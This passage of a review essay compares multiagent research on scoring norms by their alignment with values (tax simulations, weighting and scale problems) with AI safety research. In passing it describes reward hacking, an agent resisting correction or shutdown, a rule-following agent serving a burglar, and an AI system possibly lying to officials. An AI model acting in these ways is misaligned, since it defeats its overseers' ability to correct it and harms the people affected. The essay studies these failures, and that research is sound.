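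On 88 test goals, another language model rated the quality of the full program's rules at 81.0%, compared with 68.8% for rules that a model wrote directly. In a separate automatic check of whether the plan was feasible, the full program passed 51.1% of the time and the model writing directly never passed. A version of the program that took no options from a language model passed 77.3% of the time, with a quality of 67.2%. Kong and colleagues rank the full program first by giving quality 80% of the weight. With equal weights, the version without the language model's options would score higher, at about 72 compared with 66. Strangely, a version that ignored the records also passed more often than the full program (74.6%), which raises doubts about how well the check measures feasibility.

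All the full program's rules also passed a further test on 53 tasks taken from real policies such as the GitLab handbook. These tasks were easier because each came with a card listing the trigger, the required conduct and the evidence. No one had to follow the rules in any of these tests, so a punctuality rule could pass even if it would not make employees arrive on time.

### Joining logic to language models

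One response to these weaknesses is to use a language model for interpretation and conventional software for control. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) notes that developers currently add norms to agents built on language models by hand, and that these norms work only in a limited way. Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that a language model alone does not guarantee that an agent will keep its commitments. They suggest storing norms and commitments outside the model and giving it the relevant ones at each decision. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds a governance framework on earlier research, including electronic institutions and AMELI.

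*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed of these designs, which is for software teams in which a few people work with many agents. Each agent has explicit beliefs, goals and plans written in AgentSpeak, a programming language for agents. When the explicit rules don't cover a situation, the agent can ask a language model whether a feature is feasible, for example, or have it write the code.

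A component called the normative reasoner checks the agent's goals, plans and actions in turn. It rejects or revises goals that conflict with a norm, such as storing data that a privacy rule protects. It filters out plans that break a norm, such as one that writes a secret key into the program. If an action breaks a norm, for example when a badly configured tool records users' internet addresses, the reasoner detects this and deletes the addresses.

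Agents and people coordinate through commitments of the form C(x, y, r, u), which means that x promises y to bring about u if r happens. For example, a testing agent promises to send a coding agent test results once new code arrives. If it fails, the system automatically creates a new commitment, such as one to hand the task to a human reviewer. People can make promises in ordinary language, which a language model translates into this form.

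The design makes norms easy to inspect, but its guarantee depends on how accurate the translation and the checks are. Software can easily check whether test results arrived on time, but checking whether code leaks private information is much harder, and if a language model has to decide, its mistakes carry over into the reasoner's conclusions. The printed format for norms also has no field for whether a norm obliges, forbids or permits something, which a reasoner would need. Dam and colleagues have implemented the core of the individual agents, but still plan to implement norms that govern a whole team and to test the design with developers.

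### Has anyone measured the alignment of such a society?

Nobody appears to have published a degree of alignment, in the sense of Sierra and colleagues, for norms in a society of language-model agents. Calculating one would mean holding the value fixed and comparing norms. *Human Values Matter* (2026) instead assigns Schwartz's values to a community of agents and studies how the agents behave.

The closest calculation is in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, which scores sets of written rules by the results of repeated simulations. Six agents gather resources for two building projects over 40 turns, and every ten turns the simulation eliminates whoever has contributed least. The score is

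0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict,

or 0 if this is negative. Rules that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, rules by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.332, and the best rules from the automatic search scored 0.556. Since four of the six agents always die, survival cannot exceed 1/3 and the total cannot exceed 0.6. The best rules therefore came close to the maximum, almost entirely by raising productivity. The paper calls the score "stability", but it mixes several aims and would not show whether the rules served equality, for example.

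Measuring alignment with a single value would not require new mathematics. Suppose language-model agents act for Ana, Ben and Chloe, the three volunteers who divide twelve tasks, and the designer wants to know how well a written rule promotes equality. The calculation needs three things:

- A description of each state, here the number of tasks each volunteer has done. It should come from the app's records and not from the agents' own accounts.
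- A value grounding, such as the earlier score based on how many tasks would have to change hands.
- Repeated simulations, because the same agents can respond differently to the same rule.

If four simulations ended in (4, 4, 4), (5, 4, 3), (5, 4, 3) and (8, 3, 1), the scores would be 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, and the estimated degree of alignment would be 0.625. The random error would be about 0.22, far too large to compare similar rules. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 470 simulations, close to the 500 that Montes and Sierra used for each tax system. That many simulations take little computation when agents follow a formula, but a lot when every decision requires a language model. The search for constitutions used only two simulations per candidate. Its best candidate scored 0.577 during the search and 0.556 over ten runs. A drop is expected when a program picks the highest scorer from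 many candidates, because the top score is usually due partly to luck.

The result would also apply only to a particular model and wording. If a module can learn "gramblix" but not "zorbax", a small change to a rule could change its degree of alignment, and so could an update to the model. A designer would have to repeat the measurement after each change.

Whether the simulation is realistic depends on whom the agents represent. Agents that stand in for people have to behave like those people, but *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) warns that agents may not hold the values researchers assign to them, in which case a simulation reflects the model's own tendencies. If the real participants are language-model agents, the designer can run copies of them under each rule instead of guessing how they would respond, as Montes and Sierra had to do with their tax evaders. But on an open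 platform, the host would still not know what instructions the agents' owners had given them.

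## What must be assumed for alignment to be a number?

Treating a degree of alignment such as 0.7 as a measurement requires assumptions about ethics, scales and how people behave. Some of these assumptions matter little when a designer compares two norms on one value, but a great deal when several values are involved.

### Judging a norm by its results

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consequentialism about acts as the view that whether an act is right depends only on the consequences of the act or of something related to it, such as a general rule. The degree of alignment extends this view to norms. Suppose a government can catch the same tax evaders either by checking bank records or by reading everyone's private messages. Both norms lead to the same distribution of wealth, so they get the same scores for equality and fairness. Many people would still reject the second norm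 because it violates a right.

The designer can reply by adding privacy as a third value and recording in each state whose messages the government has read. This answers many objections of this kind, since almost anything that happens under a norm can become part of the state. But it doesn't make privacy an absolute right. If reading ten people's messages stopped a hacker from reading a thousand people's, a score that counts violations would favour reading the ten. Someone who thinks a government must never read private messages would disagree. To respect that view, the designer has to exclude the norm before the search begins and can then rank the remaining norms by their degree of alignment.

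Another option is to judge actions instead of outcomes. Montes and Sierra describe the earlier norm selection methods as implicitly deontological, or based on duty, because they take a norm's support for a value as given. Serramia and colleagues later derived this support from judgements about actions, but they still added up the scores across values, so their method needs the values to share a scale, as a consequentialist one does.

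### Do equality and fairness share a scale?

Sierra and colleagues concede in a footnote that consequentialism "eventually commits to commensurable values", roughly meaning values that can be measured on a common scale. They add that it doesn't commit anyone to a particular way of combining them. But the designer must then choose how to score and combine the values, and that choice can determine which norm ranks highest.

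When norm systems are judged by the lower of their two scores, rescaling one value can change which system ranks higher. In the tax society, System X, which Montes and Sierra designed for both values combined, scores 0.71 on equality and 0.88 on fairness. System Y, which they designed to make the lower of the two scores as high as possible, scores 0.74 on both, so it ranks higher by 0.74 to 0.71. If every fairness score is halved, X has 0.71 and 0.44, Y has 0.74 and 0.37, and X ranks higher by 0.44 to 0.37, although neither society has changed. This calculation is not in their paper.

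Their definition seems to allow the change, since it only requires scores to lie between -1 and 1. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that a state strongly promotes the value, which could be a reason to give a society with every evader in the poorest group 1 and not 0.5. But a designer might reasonably think that punishing evaders is only part of fairness, and that such a society promotes it only moderately. Montes and Sierra chose the same bounds for all values to make them easier to compare, but the bounds can't show that the best possible result for one value matters as much as the best for another.

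*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains a rule from S. S. Stevens that helps here. We can measure a length in inches or centimetres, and both are legitimate, so we should use only statistics that stay the same when we switch. Stevens classified scales by the changes they allow:

- On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning, as with places in a race. Any change that preserves the order is legitimate.
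- On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.
- On a ratio scale, the zero is fixed and only the unit is arbitrary, as with length.

The table applies this test to three ways of combining equality and fairness. Each cell gives the results for X and Y, then the winner. The last column scores equality as 0.2 − G instead of 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, so that G = 0.2 counts as neutral.

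| Method | Published scores | Fairness halved | Different neutral point for equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower score | 0.71, 0.74: Y | 0.44, 0.37: X | 0.055, 0.070: Y |
| Sum | 1.59, 1.48: X | 1.15, 1.11: X | 0.935, 0.810: X |
| Product | 0.62, 0.55: X | 0.31, 0.27: X | 0.048, 0.052: Y |

Changing the unit of one value cannot reverse the order of the products, because it multiplies both by the same number, but moving the zero can. Sums keep their order when the zero moves, since the same amount is added to both, but changing the unit can reverse it. If we divided fairness by ten instead of two, Y would win by 0.81 to 0.80. A ranking by the lower score is sensitive to both changes.

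A designer who uses the sum doesn't need to know exactly how much weight fairness has relative to equality. X is 0.14 better on fairness and Y is 0.03 better on equality, so X has the higher sum if one point of fairness counts for more than about 0.21 points of equality (0.03 ÷ 0.14). People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that it is higher than that.

### When neither option is better

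Some philosophers deny that any exchange rate between values exists. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that the word "incommensurable" covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) distinguish two of these ideas. In the weaker sense, we can rank two options but can't say how much better one is. In the stronger sense, neither option is better, and they are not equally good.

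The main argument for the stronger kind uses a small improvement. Joseph Raz imagines someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. Residents might likewise think neither X nor Y is better. A single total must either rank one above the other, which they deny, or tie them. If it ties them, a version of X with slightly more equality must beat Y, and they may deny that too. If they do, no single total can express their judgement.

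Critics reply that one option may be better without our knowing it, or that "better" is vague, like "bald". Chang argues instead that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On any of these views, an exact total is more precise than the residents' judgements can support.

This also suggests that the concession in the footnote goes too far. According to *Varieties of Consequentialism*, consequentialists agree on little beyond the idea that the status of an action depends on how its outcomes rank. A ranking can leave some outcomes unranked relative to each other. Amartya Sen proposed that a choice is justified if no alternative is better, so a designer could measure each value separately, discard any norm system for which a better one exists, and treat the rest as acceptable. The menu of tax systems by Riad and colleagues fits this approach. Values need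 to be commensurable only when someone wants a single degree of alignment for several of them.

Under Sen's rule, a regulator who revises norms repeatedly could leave a society worse off than it started, even though each step is justified. The regulator could replace X with a slightly worse version of Y, and later replace that with a slightly worse version of X. The regulator can avoid this by keeping a record of past systems and refusing any new system that is worse than one of them.

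### What weights cannot express

Even if values share a scale, a weighted sum can exclude sensible compromises between norm systems, as it can between a learning agent's policies. Suppose there are three systems:

| System | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Q is Pareto optimal, but it never ranks first under a weighted average of equality and fairness. If equality has weight w and fairness has weight 1 − w, P scores 0.1 + 0.8w, R scores 0.9 − 0.8w and Q scores 0.4. For any w between 0 and 1, at least one of P and R scores 0.5 or more.

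This matters less if the designer may choose at random. Tossing a coin between P and R gives an average of 0.5 on both values, which beats Q. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, for agents with discounted rewards and policies that don't change over time, the achievable totals form a convex set, so for any Pareto-optimal point there are weights that recover it. Randomizing works well for an agent that makes many small choices, but poorly for a country choosing a tax system, because however the coin lands, the society is either very unequal or very unfair.

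A designer can reach Q with a different formula. Tchebycheff scoring ranks options by their largest shortfall from an ideal point on any single value, and the smallest such shortfall wins. If the ideal is 1 on both values, the largest shortfall is 0.9 for P and R and 0.6 for Q, so Q wins. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed version worked best when the Pareto-optimal points had this kind of shape. However, Tchebycheff scoring requires an ideal point, which the program usually has to estimate, and it still has the scale problem because it compares shortfalls on different values.

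Weights also can't fully express strict priority, which the philosopher James Griffin calls "trumping", where any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. Suppose safety trumps comfort, and we give safety a weight of 1,000 and comfort a weight of 1. A norm that is 0.0005 worse for safety and 1 better for comfort loses 0.5 points and gains 1, so it scores higher despite being less safe. If there are finitely many policies, some weight is large enough to prevent this, which is why ethical embedding can offer a guarantee. But tax rates can vary by any amount, so a larger weight only makes the exceptions smaller. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show more generally that a single reward of the standard kind cannot express most tasks with several objectives.

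*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore keeps the rewards separate and uses the second only to break ties on the first. If only one policy is best on the first, the second has no effect. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this by having the user rank the rewards by importance and set thresholds. For example, a designer could require that at least 85% of evaders end up in the poorest group on average, then choose the most equal system that qualifies. X has 94% and Y has 87%, so both qualify, and Y is chosen because it is more equal. With a 90% requirement, only X qualifies. Halving the fairness scores changes neither result, because the threshold applies to the percentage of evaders.

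Thresholds can mislead a learning agent when the results of its actions are partly random. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a case where the agent meets its threshold at each decision but ends up with a Pareto-dominated policy, meaning another policy is at least as good on every objective and better on one.

### Does the score capture the value?

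To calculate alignment, the designer must choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the value. A proxy may work well in ordinary cases but fail when a program searches for the highest score. In the tax society, the search for a high fairness score made the evaders poor by a method that also impoverished many honest agents.

Any search program ranks two states with the same score equally. The fairness score doesn't measure how poor the honest agents in the poorest group become, so the program will impoverish them if that makes it easier to keep the evaders poor.

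A defender can say that an explicit proxy at least lets people find and correct its faults. Montes and Sierra recommend examining the results, revising the choices and searching again. This is sensible, but two of the tools they offer, Shapley values and compatibility, are calculated from the same scores and so cannot reveal that a score measures the wrong thing. Their plots of everyone's wealth are more useful here. A more direct test would be to show people pairs of final societies without the scores and ask which is fairer. The pairs should include societies that the search produced, because a proxy is most likely to fail there.

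### Will people behave as they do in the simulation?

The scores of 0.71 and 0.88 describe a tax society in which nobody responds strategically to the norms, and System X shows how much such responses can matter. It taxes the poorest group at 2% and the next group at 79%, but gives the poorest group only 2% of the common fund and the next group 28%. If we estimate the first step from each group's average starting wealth and ignore evasion, an agent with 19 is in the poorest group and ends with about 22, while an agent with 21 is in the next group and ends with about 49. An agent just below the line could therefore gain about 25 by borrowing 2 before the ranking and repaying it afterwards. Each group has exactly 40 places, so the borrower would push someone else down, who would then have the same reason to borrow.

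Montes and Sierra's method works with any model of how agents decide, so their definition of alignment doesn't depend on a particular one. The designer still has to find a believable model. If the same norm ranks first whether the simulated agents are obedient, selfish or careless, its rank deserves more trust than a score from any one of these simulations.

The original definition avoids modelling what people choose by treating all paths as equally likely. The result then depends on how finely the designer divides the actions. Suppose a driver at a junction can stop, with a preference of 0 for safety, or go, with a preference of -0.6. The average is -0.3. If the designer splits stopping into braking gently and braking hard, the average becomes -0.2, although the junction is just as dangerous. Weighting paths by their probabilities solves this in principle, but those probabilities depend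 partly on what people choose, so the designer still needs a model of their behaviour.

### Values that change

Barez and Torr list changes in values, norms and environments among the things their formalism cannot track. A designer can repeat the calculation as gradual changes occur, and can also use the exchange rate to see how much change is possible before the decision changes. By the weighted sum, X remains the better choice until a point of fairness is worth less than 0.21 points of equality.

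A norm that changes people's values is harder to deal with. Residents who grow up with an equal refund might come to care more about equality, and then judge the refund more favourably than their parents did. If the designer used these later values, a norm could get a high score because living under it had led people to like it. Using the values people hold when they make the decision avoids this, but gives no weight to what they may learn from living under the norm.

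### Which comparisons survive

Comparing two norms on one value requires more than an ordering of states, though no exchange rate between values, because the degree of alignment is an average. Suppose one norm always puts five of the ten evaders in the poorest group, while another puts nine there half the time and none the other half. The first has the higher average share, 50% against 45%. If we instead score fairness by the square of the share, which ranks the final states in the same order, the second norm scores higher, 0.405 against 0.25. The designer therefore has to decide whether moving from none to five evaders matters as much as moving from five to ten.

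| Claim about norms A and B | What must have meaning |
|---|---|
| Every outcome of A is better for equality than every outcome of B | The order of the states |
| A has a higher degree of alignment with equality than B | Differences between states |
| A promotes equality and B demotes it | Differences and a neutral point |
| A is twice as aligned with equality as B | Differences and a fixed zero |
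| A is better than B on both equality and fairness | Differences within each value |
| A has a higher sum than B | An exchange rate between the values |
| A's lower score is higher than B's | An exchange rate and matching zeros |

X and Y both score higher on equality and fairness than the unchanged society, which scores 0.34 for equality and -0.59 for fairness. A designer who trusts the proxies and the simulation can therefore recommend either one over doing nothing, without deciding how to weigh fairness against equality. To choose between X and Y, the designer must make that decision or use a threshold instead.

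## How does this research relate to AI safety, and why do the two rarely cite each other?

In AI safety research, the value alignment problem concerns AI systems, not norms. Sierra and colleagues present their question as a version of that problem. They start from the informal problem of how well agents' decisions fit the values those agents hold. They reason that since norms govern behaviour, one can study the alignment of the norms instead.

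This substitution works only as far as norms determine what agents do. Sierra and colleagues accept that agents may obey the norms while acting on different values. A norm can therefore score well even if some of the agents under it want something harmful, the kind of case that worries safety researchers.

### Bad tea and good averages

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give a definition from the safety tradition that is precise enough to compare with a degree of alignment. A user's stated goal is misaligned if the robot could carry out some plan that achieves what the user said but not what the user wanted. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea, wanting good tea but not thinking to say so. The plan the robot rates best uses the nearest leaves, which are poor.

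Mechergui and Sreedharan trace such mistakes largely to the user's false beliefs about the robot. Suppose the user also supplies a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The robot cannot climb ladders, but it can work out what the user expected to be true at the end, such as tea made from good leaves and a ladder standing by the cupboard. It can then ask which of these matter and find its own way to achieve them.

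The robot has to discover the true goal, whereas a degree of alignment starts from a value that somebody has already defined. The two definitions also treat rare failures differently. Suppose 10,000 plans achieve the stated goal and only one produces bad tea. The goal is misaligned by Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition, but the degree of alignment is 0.9998 if good tea scores 1 and bad tea scores -1. That average is a fair summary if the robot picks a plan at random, but it is very misleading if the bad plan is the quickest, because the robot will then choose it every time.

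Many of the systems that safety researchers study are too complicated for this kind of analysis. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how the field relies on benchmarks and on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* lists the failures that most concern researchers, including reward hacking, where an agent earns reward through a loophole without doing the intended task, and incorrigibility, where an agent resists correction or shutdown because either would interfere with its objective.

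| | Research on norms | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| What is aligned | A norm or norm system | An AI system, or the goal someone gives it |
| With what | A named value, such as equality | What designers, users or humanity intend or value |
| How researchers show it | They score the paths possible under the norm | They prove properties of simple systems and test complicated ones |
| Feared failure | The rules make things worse by the chosen value | The system pursues the wrong goal, exploits its reward or resists correction |

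### A burglar on the favours app

To see what each definition misses, suppose neighbours exchange favours through an app like uHelp, which gives each job to the volunteer who has done the fewest. A new member joins through a software agent whose real aim is to learn which houses are empty. The agent offers to water plants and feed cats, takes its turn, and breaks no rule. The app's rule for assigning jobs can still score 1 for alignment with equality.

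A safety researcher would ask what the burglar's agent is trying to do, and would call it misaligned with the neighbours' interests, even though it is fully aligned with the intentions of the burglar who owns it. Anyone who claims that an AI system is aligned has to say whose intentions count, just as anyone who claims that a norm is aligned has to say with which value.

The app's designer could add security as a second value and record burglaries in the state of the world. The score would then reflect the harm, but only if the designer thought of burglars and included some in the simulation. An electronic institution would not help, because its software cannot block a burglary that happens outside the platform.

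This limitation is minor for a shopping agent that can only place bids, but it matters more as agents become more capable. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* quotes a warning by Vamplew and colleagues that alignment becomes harder, and failures more harmful, as an agent becomes more intelligent, can take more actions and works in a broader domain. A designer who writes rules for such an agent has to foresee more ways it could cause harm while obeying them.

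### A lawful permit

An obedient assistant can still cause harm under bad rules. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of a powerful company that uses an AI system to get permits for an infrastructure project. The project forces many people out of their homes before they have had a chance to oppose it democratically. If the system does exactly what the company wants and every permit is lawful, making it follow instructions more faithfully would not help the residents, because the problem is a rule that allows approval before they can object.

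A degree of alignment suits this problem well. Suppose the value is participation, and the designer scores each outcome as 2 × (share of affected residents who could object before approval) − 1. If 10% can object under the present rule, that rule scores −0.8. If a 60-day waiting period raises the share to 80%, the new rule scores 0.6. These numbers are invented, but a legislator could make this comparison without access to the company's software.

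Someone who defines alignment by the interests of humanity could reply, without contradiction, that the company's system is misaligned and should have refused. But if one company's system refused, a competitor could use one that did not, whereas a waiting period would apply to both companies. The waiting period would not, however, reveal whether the system was lying to the planning office.

### Who cites whom

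Multiagent researchers do cite work on AI safety, though some cite very little. The paper by Sierra and colleagues has 24 references, one of them to a safety researcher, Stuart Russell. They cite him when describing an approach that aims to prove that autonomous systems comply with values, and they place their own work within it. The other approaches they mention are writing guidelines and standards, and treating values as design requirements from the start.

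Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues engage with safety research much more closely. They take the term "value learning problem" from Nate Soares and cite Jan Leike and colleagues on learning rewards from human feedback. They also discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what a person wants by working with them. They criticize such methods for learning values only implicitly. A machine may learn to act as people wish, but nobody can tell from its reward how it interprets safety or fairness. This objection is reasonable, and they respond to it by using a separate reward for each value.

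They are less reliable on Russell's three principles. Russell says a machine should maximise the realisation of human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn them from human behaviour. Their summary instead gives the second principle as knowing how the preferences are defined. This error matters because Russell argues that uncertainty about the preferences gives a machine a reason to let people correct it or switch it off.

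In the other direction, Mechergui and Sreedharan cite three papers from the multiagent tradition, by Lera-Leri and colleagues, Serramia and colleagues, and Montes and Sierra. They call this work "a parallel thread" that is orthogonal to their own but compatible with it. In their view, the multiagent work determines which values an agent should have, and their own work ensures that the agent acts on those values. This describes the search for a consensus value system quite well, but it doesn't fit Montes and Sierra, whose program changes tax rates and leaves the agents as they are.

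Barez and Torr restated the degree of alignment for safety researchers. Their 18 references include four to research on norms in multiagent systems and at least five to well-known safety papers. They claim that their formalism captures how the safety community informally describes alignment, and they cite a paper on corrigibility by Soares and colleagues. But their calculation assumes that a car drives slowly whenever a norm requires it, so the calculation could not detect a car that would resist being switched off.

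*Full-Stack Alignment* is the clearest case of neglect. It calls for explicit, structured representations of values that people can inspect and dispute, which is close to what Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomies are meant to provide. Yet none of its 177 references is to work by Sierra, Osman, Serramia, Montes or Rodriguez-Soto. It does cite Bench-Capon's history of argumentation in AI and law. It also cites Barez and Torr, and a 2024 paper from the main multiagent conference on learning norms, but each of those shares an author with *Full-Stack Alignment*.

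*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* is the most thorough attempt to cover both literatures. It reviews 172 papers, of which 128 were selected from the 734 found in a Scopus search for papers up to November 2023, and 44 were added from bibliographies. They include safety papers by Soares and Russell as well as work by Noriega, Serramia, Lera-Leri and Bench-Capon. On two of the review's six themes, more passages come from Noriega and colleagues than from anyone else. However, the reviewers added search terms for multiagent systems after noticing that the topic was relevant, so the number of multiagent systems papers in the review does not show how visible that work is to researchers outside the field. One of the reviewers, Marina De Vos, also studies norms in multiagent systems.

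These reference lists show that each field sometimes cites the other, but not how often, because they come from a few papers that deal directly with values or norms. Such papers are probably more likely than most to cite the other field. A fair test would be to count how many of each field's main papers the other field's largest surveys cite.

### A different divide

Roytburg and Miller studied a different divide. They measured how often researchers in AI safety, who focus on controlling capable systems, work with researchers in AI ethics, who focus on present harms such as biased decisions. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one field.

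That overall figure probably exaggerates the separation. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and the corresponding figure for ethics was 68.2%. These two percentages are exactly consistent with the overall figure if the calculation includes only people who work purely on one side. If it does, it leaves out the 51% of authors in the network who had a mixed record, and they are the people most likely to connect the camps.

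Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety to ethics, and they take this as a sign that contact between the two fields depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of this concentration comes from the overall structure of the network, in which a few authors have a great many collaborators.

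None of the twelve venues is a multiagent conference. Four cover machine learning or AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or security. The list omits the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, where Serramia and colleagues presented their 2018 work on norm selection. One of the general conferences may well have published some research on norms, but the study sorts papers only into safety, ethics and a mixture of the two. It also counts co-authors, and researchers can read and cite one another without writing a paper together. The 83.1% therefore does not measure how much safety researchers and multiagent researchers ignore each other.

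### Why the two stay apart

The best-supported explanation is that the two sides study different things. Finding the tax rate that best promotes equality, for example, does little to show whether a model is deceiving its testers. Some researchers on each side have looked at the other literature and decided that it did not answer their question. Mechergui and Sreedharan knew about the research on values in multiagent systems and treated it as a separate task. Barez and Torr mention research on whether trained agents tend to seek power, but explain that their own concern is norms and values specified in advance.

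Both fields use the term "value alignment", which adds to the confusion. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* found that papers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and that some never define alignment. It says the definition used by Serramia and colleagues seems "far removed from the others in the literature". A reader who searches for "value alignment" will find papers from both fields, and may mistake one about norms for an odd attempt to solve the problem of controlling AI. The boundary between the fields is blurry, though. The same review groups the definition used by Lera-Leri and colleagues, who also work in the multiagent tradition, with definitions from outside it.

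The two fields differ more over remedies than over their founding worries, so those worries explain less of the citation gap than one might expect. Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence strongly influenced AI safety, and about a quarter of the papers in the review's first round of coding cited him. But that round covered both traditions, so the figure doesn't show that only one of them cites him. Sierra and colleagues also begin from a worry that a safety researcher would recognise, that autonomous systems behave in increasingly complex ways and become difficult to regulate.

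Differences in method and scale are a plausible reason the two fields rarely cite each other today. The main experiments on norms use two players or a few hundred simple agents, while much safety research concerns language models trained on human feedback. An engineer training such a model cannot easily use a result about simulated taxpayers. This explanation works less well for the smaller, more formal part of safety research. For example, Mechergui and Sreedharan study a robot in a setting about as simple as the prisoner's dilemma, and they still found little use for the research on norms.

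Separate conferences probably matter because they affect whom researchers meet. The links between the fields seem to depend on individuals. Fazl Barez restated the degree of alignment and later co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*. Tan Zhi-Xuan co-wrote both that paper and the conference paper on learning norms that it cites. But these are only two people, and authors tend to cite their own work.

The evidence that funding or geography explains the lack of citations is weaker still. Spanish and European grants supported the work of Sierra and colleagues and of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, while *Full-Stack Alignment* comes mostly from researchers in the United States, Britain or Canada. This could reduce contact, but it could also make no difference, since the papers are free to read online and Barez and Torr, at Oxford, found the definition from Barcelona.

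### Norms that nobody wrote down

Gillian Hadfield's research on normative competence brings the study of norms into AI alignment in another way. In the debate experiments described earlier, Wynn, Hadfield and colleagues tested whether language models can discover a group's hidden rules, an ability they consider largely overlooked in alignment research. Current methods train a model on the judgements of individuals, or on some combination of them. Wynn and colleagues argue that this cannot teach a model the norms of a particular group, which vary from place to place, change quickly, and often go unstated.

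Hadfield's group uses "norm" to mean a pattern of behaviour that lasts because a group's members punish those who depart from it, while Sierra and colleagues mean a rule that a designer can enact. Hadfield's group asks whether an agent can find out what a community expects, while a degree of alignment shows whether meeting that expectation serves a value. An agent needs help with both, because one that learned every local norm perfectly would also learn to exclude newcomers if that was the custom.

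Hadfield's work also raises a difficulty for anyone who scores norms. Wynn and colleagues point to research suggesting that arbitrary norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, help to keep a whole system of norms stable. This may be because they give people frequent, harmless opportunities to see whether others will enforce a rule. A designer might abolish a dress code because its degree of alignment with safety is 0. That would be a mistake if people then became less willing to enforce the rules that do protect safety. A simulation with automatic enforcement could never reveal this, because nobody in it decides whether to punish an offender.

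### Preferences without reasons

*Full-Stack Alignment* is closer to the concerns of multiagent research because it mainly argues that AI systems and institutions need to be aligned together. It also criticises two common ways of representing values, one of which is plain text, such as an instruction to be helpful. That instruction doesn't settle what a model should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, because the model could reasonably conclude that being helpful means giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts without the answers.

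The other target is preferences, and this criticism also applies to Sierra and colleagues. An ordering of options shows what someone would choose but not why, so it cannot distinguish a considered value from an addiction or a passing fashion. Sierra and colleagues do better in one respect, because they label each preference with a value and require the preference to depend on relevant properties. But their definition does not check that the label is right, so it does not rule out their own example of an "equality" function that rewards only personal gain.

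*Full-Stack Alignment* instead proposes "thick" models of value, which include some account of what makes something a value and how it relates to other values. For example, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people began with slogans or instructions. When the model asked what they would pay attention to when choosing, they mentioned things like whether she could talk to a mentor with more experience of life. Participants then judged which consideration it would be wiser to follow in a given situation, and the researchers combined the judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

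Research on norms mostly lacks this kind of evidence. But agreement that a process is fair does not show what would happen if anyone acted on the result. Someone would still have to turn "talk to a mentor" into a rule for the chatbot and find out whether girls who used it found mentors. A degree of alignment, with a suitable value grounding, could measure that.

### What each side could borrow

Safety researchers could use the methods of norm design wherever many AI agents share a platform. A company can improve each agent separately and still not know which rules to adopt for the whole group. It could choose a few values, run copies of the agents under each set of rules, and compare how the sets score on each value. Separate scores would also help with the complaint by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, since a reviewer could see that a set of rules had improved safety but reduced fairness,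 which a single reward would hide.

Researchers who design norms could in turn learn from AI safety to look for the worst case. Besides reporting an average, they could check whether any path that obeys the rules leads to a terrible result, as Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition would require. They could also replace agents that have fixed habits with ones that learn to exploit the rules. The tax society would be an easy first test. A learning agent that could borrow, and was rewarded only for its own wealth, might well learn to take a small loan just before the ranking. The designer could then correct the tax rates before anyone relied on them.
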